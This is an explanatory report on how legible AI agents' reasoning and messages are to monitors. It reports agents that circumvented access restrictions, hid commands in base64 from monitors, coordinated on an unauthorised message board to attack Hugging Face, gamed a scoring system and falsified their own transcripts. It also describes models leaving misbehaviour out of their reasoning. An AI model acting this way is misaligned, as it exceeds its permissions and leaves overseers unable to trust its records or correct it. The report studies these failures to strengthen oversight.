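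The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's tests, the model could not hide reasoning it needed inside ordinary, unrelated text. This is some evidence against a private code in one current model, but it doesn't rule out shorthand or scaffolding.

### Reasoning that leaves things out

The main problem with GPT-6 Astra may be what its reasoning omits. OpenAI found that monitors had become substantially worse at detecting misbehaviour from the model's chain of thought, because the reasoning was less likely to mention it. The model can also do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of the tasks it can do this way may have grown about tenfold.

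Astra also has much more control than earlier models over what its reasoning looks like. Their poor control was a reason to doubt that they could hide a precise message in their reasoning, but that reason is weaker for Astra. When OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded.

OpenAI is fairly confident that neither direct grading of the reasoning nor the model's architecture caused this. The change accompanied an increase in the model's ability to work without written reasoning. Other developers have seen less of it. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic reported a slight increase in control for Claude Mythos 5.1, and Google DeepMind found no increase for Gemini 4 Argon after adjusting for the length of the reasoning. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), who test models for the UK institute before release, conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*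 that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

If reasoning becomes less informative, a monitor will have to rely more on artifacts and actions. OpenAI's tests suggest that these would be enough to detect many highly destructive actions, such as deleting important data. They would be much less useful for detecting deliberately poor work, even under a rule that made every artifact readable, because a bad result looks the same whether the model failed or didn't try.

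### OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its employees use. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reports that a monitor based on GPT-5.4 Thinking reviews the messages, reasoning, commands and command results from each session within 30 minutes of its end, and sends suspicious cases to people.

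Over five months, OpenAI's monitoring system reviewed tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 conversations, or at most about one session in 10,000, triggered alerts of moderate severity, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for signs of a wider plan, such as scheming.

The reviewers mostly found agents that tried too hard to finish the job. After a system denied it access, one agent tried several ways around the restriction and disguised part of what it was doing before switching to an allowed method. OpenAI concluded that its own instructions had encouraged this behaviour and rewrote them, which made similar incidents rarer but didn't eliminate them. It found no evidence that agents had motives beyond their assigned task.

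OpenAI also found agents encoding commands in base64 to get around monitors. This is the clearest case of agents producing illegible output at work without being trained to. It is also easy for a legibility rule to handle, because any monitor with a standard decoder can read base64. A monitor could decode every command before it runs and judge the decoded version. This would be better than rejecting all base64, which programmers legitimately use for tasks such as embedding an image in a web page.

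OpenAI's system reviewed sessions only after they had ended, so it couldn't check an agent's actions beforehand. Tarre notes that faster reviews could eventually make such checks possible.

#### What the alert counts leave out

The number of alerts doesn't show how many incidents occurred. OpenAI said it couldn't yet confidently measure how much misbehaviour the monitor missed in ordinary use. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, but employees can report only the cases they notice, which are probably easier to detect.

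A later test shows how much the rate depends on the method. For the Astra system card, OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra each redo the last step of every task in a simulation. The monitor flagged 73 of Sol's attempts (0.135%) and 34 of Astra's (0.063%) at the second-highest level of severity, and none at the highest. Both rates are several times the one in 10,000 from the earlier period. This doesn't show that agents had become worse, because the models were different, the sample included only tasks in which an agent had used a tool, and OpenAI had nearly doubled the number of types of misbehaviour it tracked.

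The highest level also illustrates the base-rate problem. OpenAI reported that, by September 2026, this level had been triggered only by mistake or in artificial tests.

### Messages between agents in the July 2026 attack

In July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the incident for Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had shared an unauthorised message board for about five days, and around 700 of them joined the attack.

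How legible this traffic was depends on whether a monitor checks single entries or whole messages and files. The investigators identified about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. But the agents had split each file into hundreds or thousands of encoded pieces, so the vast majority of the board's 1.2 million entries were unreadable fragments. A monitor that checked one entry at a time could have read almost none of the entries. If it had first reassembled the files, it would have found that about nine in ten items were messages.

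The messages that the investigators published are mostly English words, often in capitals and joined by underscores. Some of the words had acquired local meanings. The agents called another agent "poisoned" if it had seen an answer it wasn't supposed to have, and called the scoring system "causal" because they believed it would check how they had obtained their answers. Wijk and colleagues at first thought that "PHASEONE" was a stage in a project, and learned only on their third visit to OpenAI that it was an agent's name. Baronchelli's agents posed the same problem for an outsider, on a much smaller scale, by calling colourless objects "red" and "green".

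The agents' private reasoning was similarly terse. One wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged? Yes transcript." A reader can work out roughly what this means, but the investigators could not fully interpret some other passages. OpenAI allowed them to publish only 30 extracts of raw reasoning, too few to estimate how much of the reasoning was readable.

The volume of the messages was a bigger obstacle than their wording. At ten seconds per message, one person would need 175 hours to read them all. The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents thought and did, many of them millions of tokens long. If the average was one million, one person would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read them. The investigators therefore used AI agents for most of the analysis, which took six days and cost about $400,000 in computing credits. Those agents made mistakes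 that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying. So a record can be too long for a small team to read in a week, even if every sentence in it is readable.

#### Readable messages that no monitor read

The agents made little effort to hide what they were doing from people. They often wrote in their reasoning that they wanted to trick the scoring system, and they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Davies and Bearman report OpenAI's view that its monitor would probably have caught them if it had been running. OpenAI was judging its own product after the event, but its view is plausible given how explicit the agents were.

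The incident shows that legible messages protect nobody unless a monitor reads them. The monitoring system OpenAI described in March covered employees' coding sessions, but these agents were running in a test. OpenAI now monitors all work in which Astra uses tools, including tests and training. A developer with a legibility rule would need the same coverage, and would have to check for channels it doesn't know about, such as the board these agents set up themselves.

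#### Readable records that were false

The agents also learned to falsify parts of their own transcripts, so that a record showed one command when the agent had run another. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to have printed "SPOOFTEST". All the cases they found were small, obvious experiments like this one, but they could not rule out having missed subtler ones.

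The 7% doesn't apply to AI agents in general. Nearly all the transcripts came from agents that had used the message board, where the technique was available to everyone, and many of those agents had been given tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. An incident like this proves that agents can falsify records without anyone asking them to, but it can't be used to estimate how often they would do so in ordinary work.

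A falsified record can be as legible as a true one, and a more convincing forgery would have given the reader no reason to doubt it. In these cases, the transcripts still showed the agents' reasoning and the steps they took to prepare the forgery, which helped the investigators. A monitor can't count on that, especially if models write down less of their reasoning. The monitor needs a record from a system that the agent can't alter, or it has to repeat the work. If the retailer's agent reports that its code passed every test, the monitor should run the tests itself.
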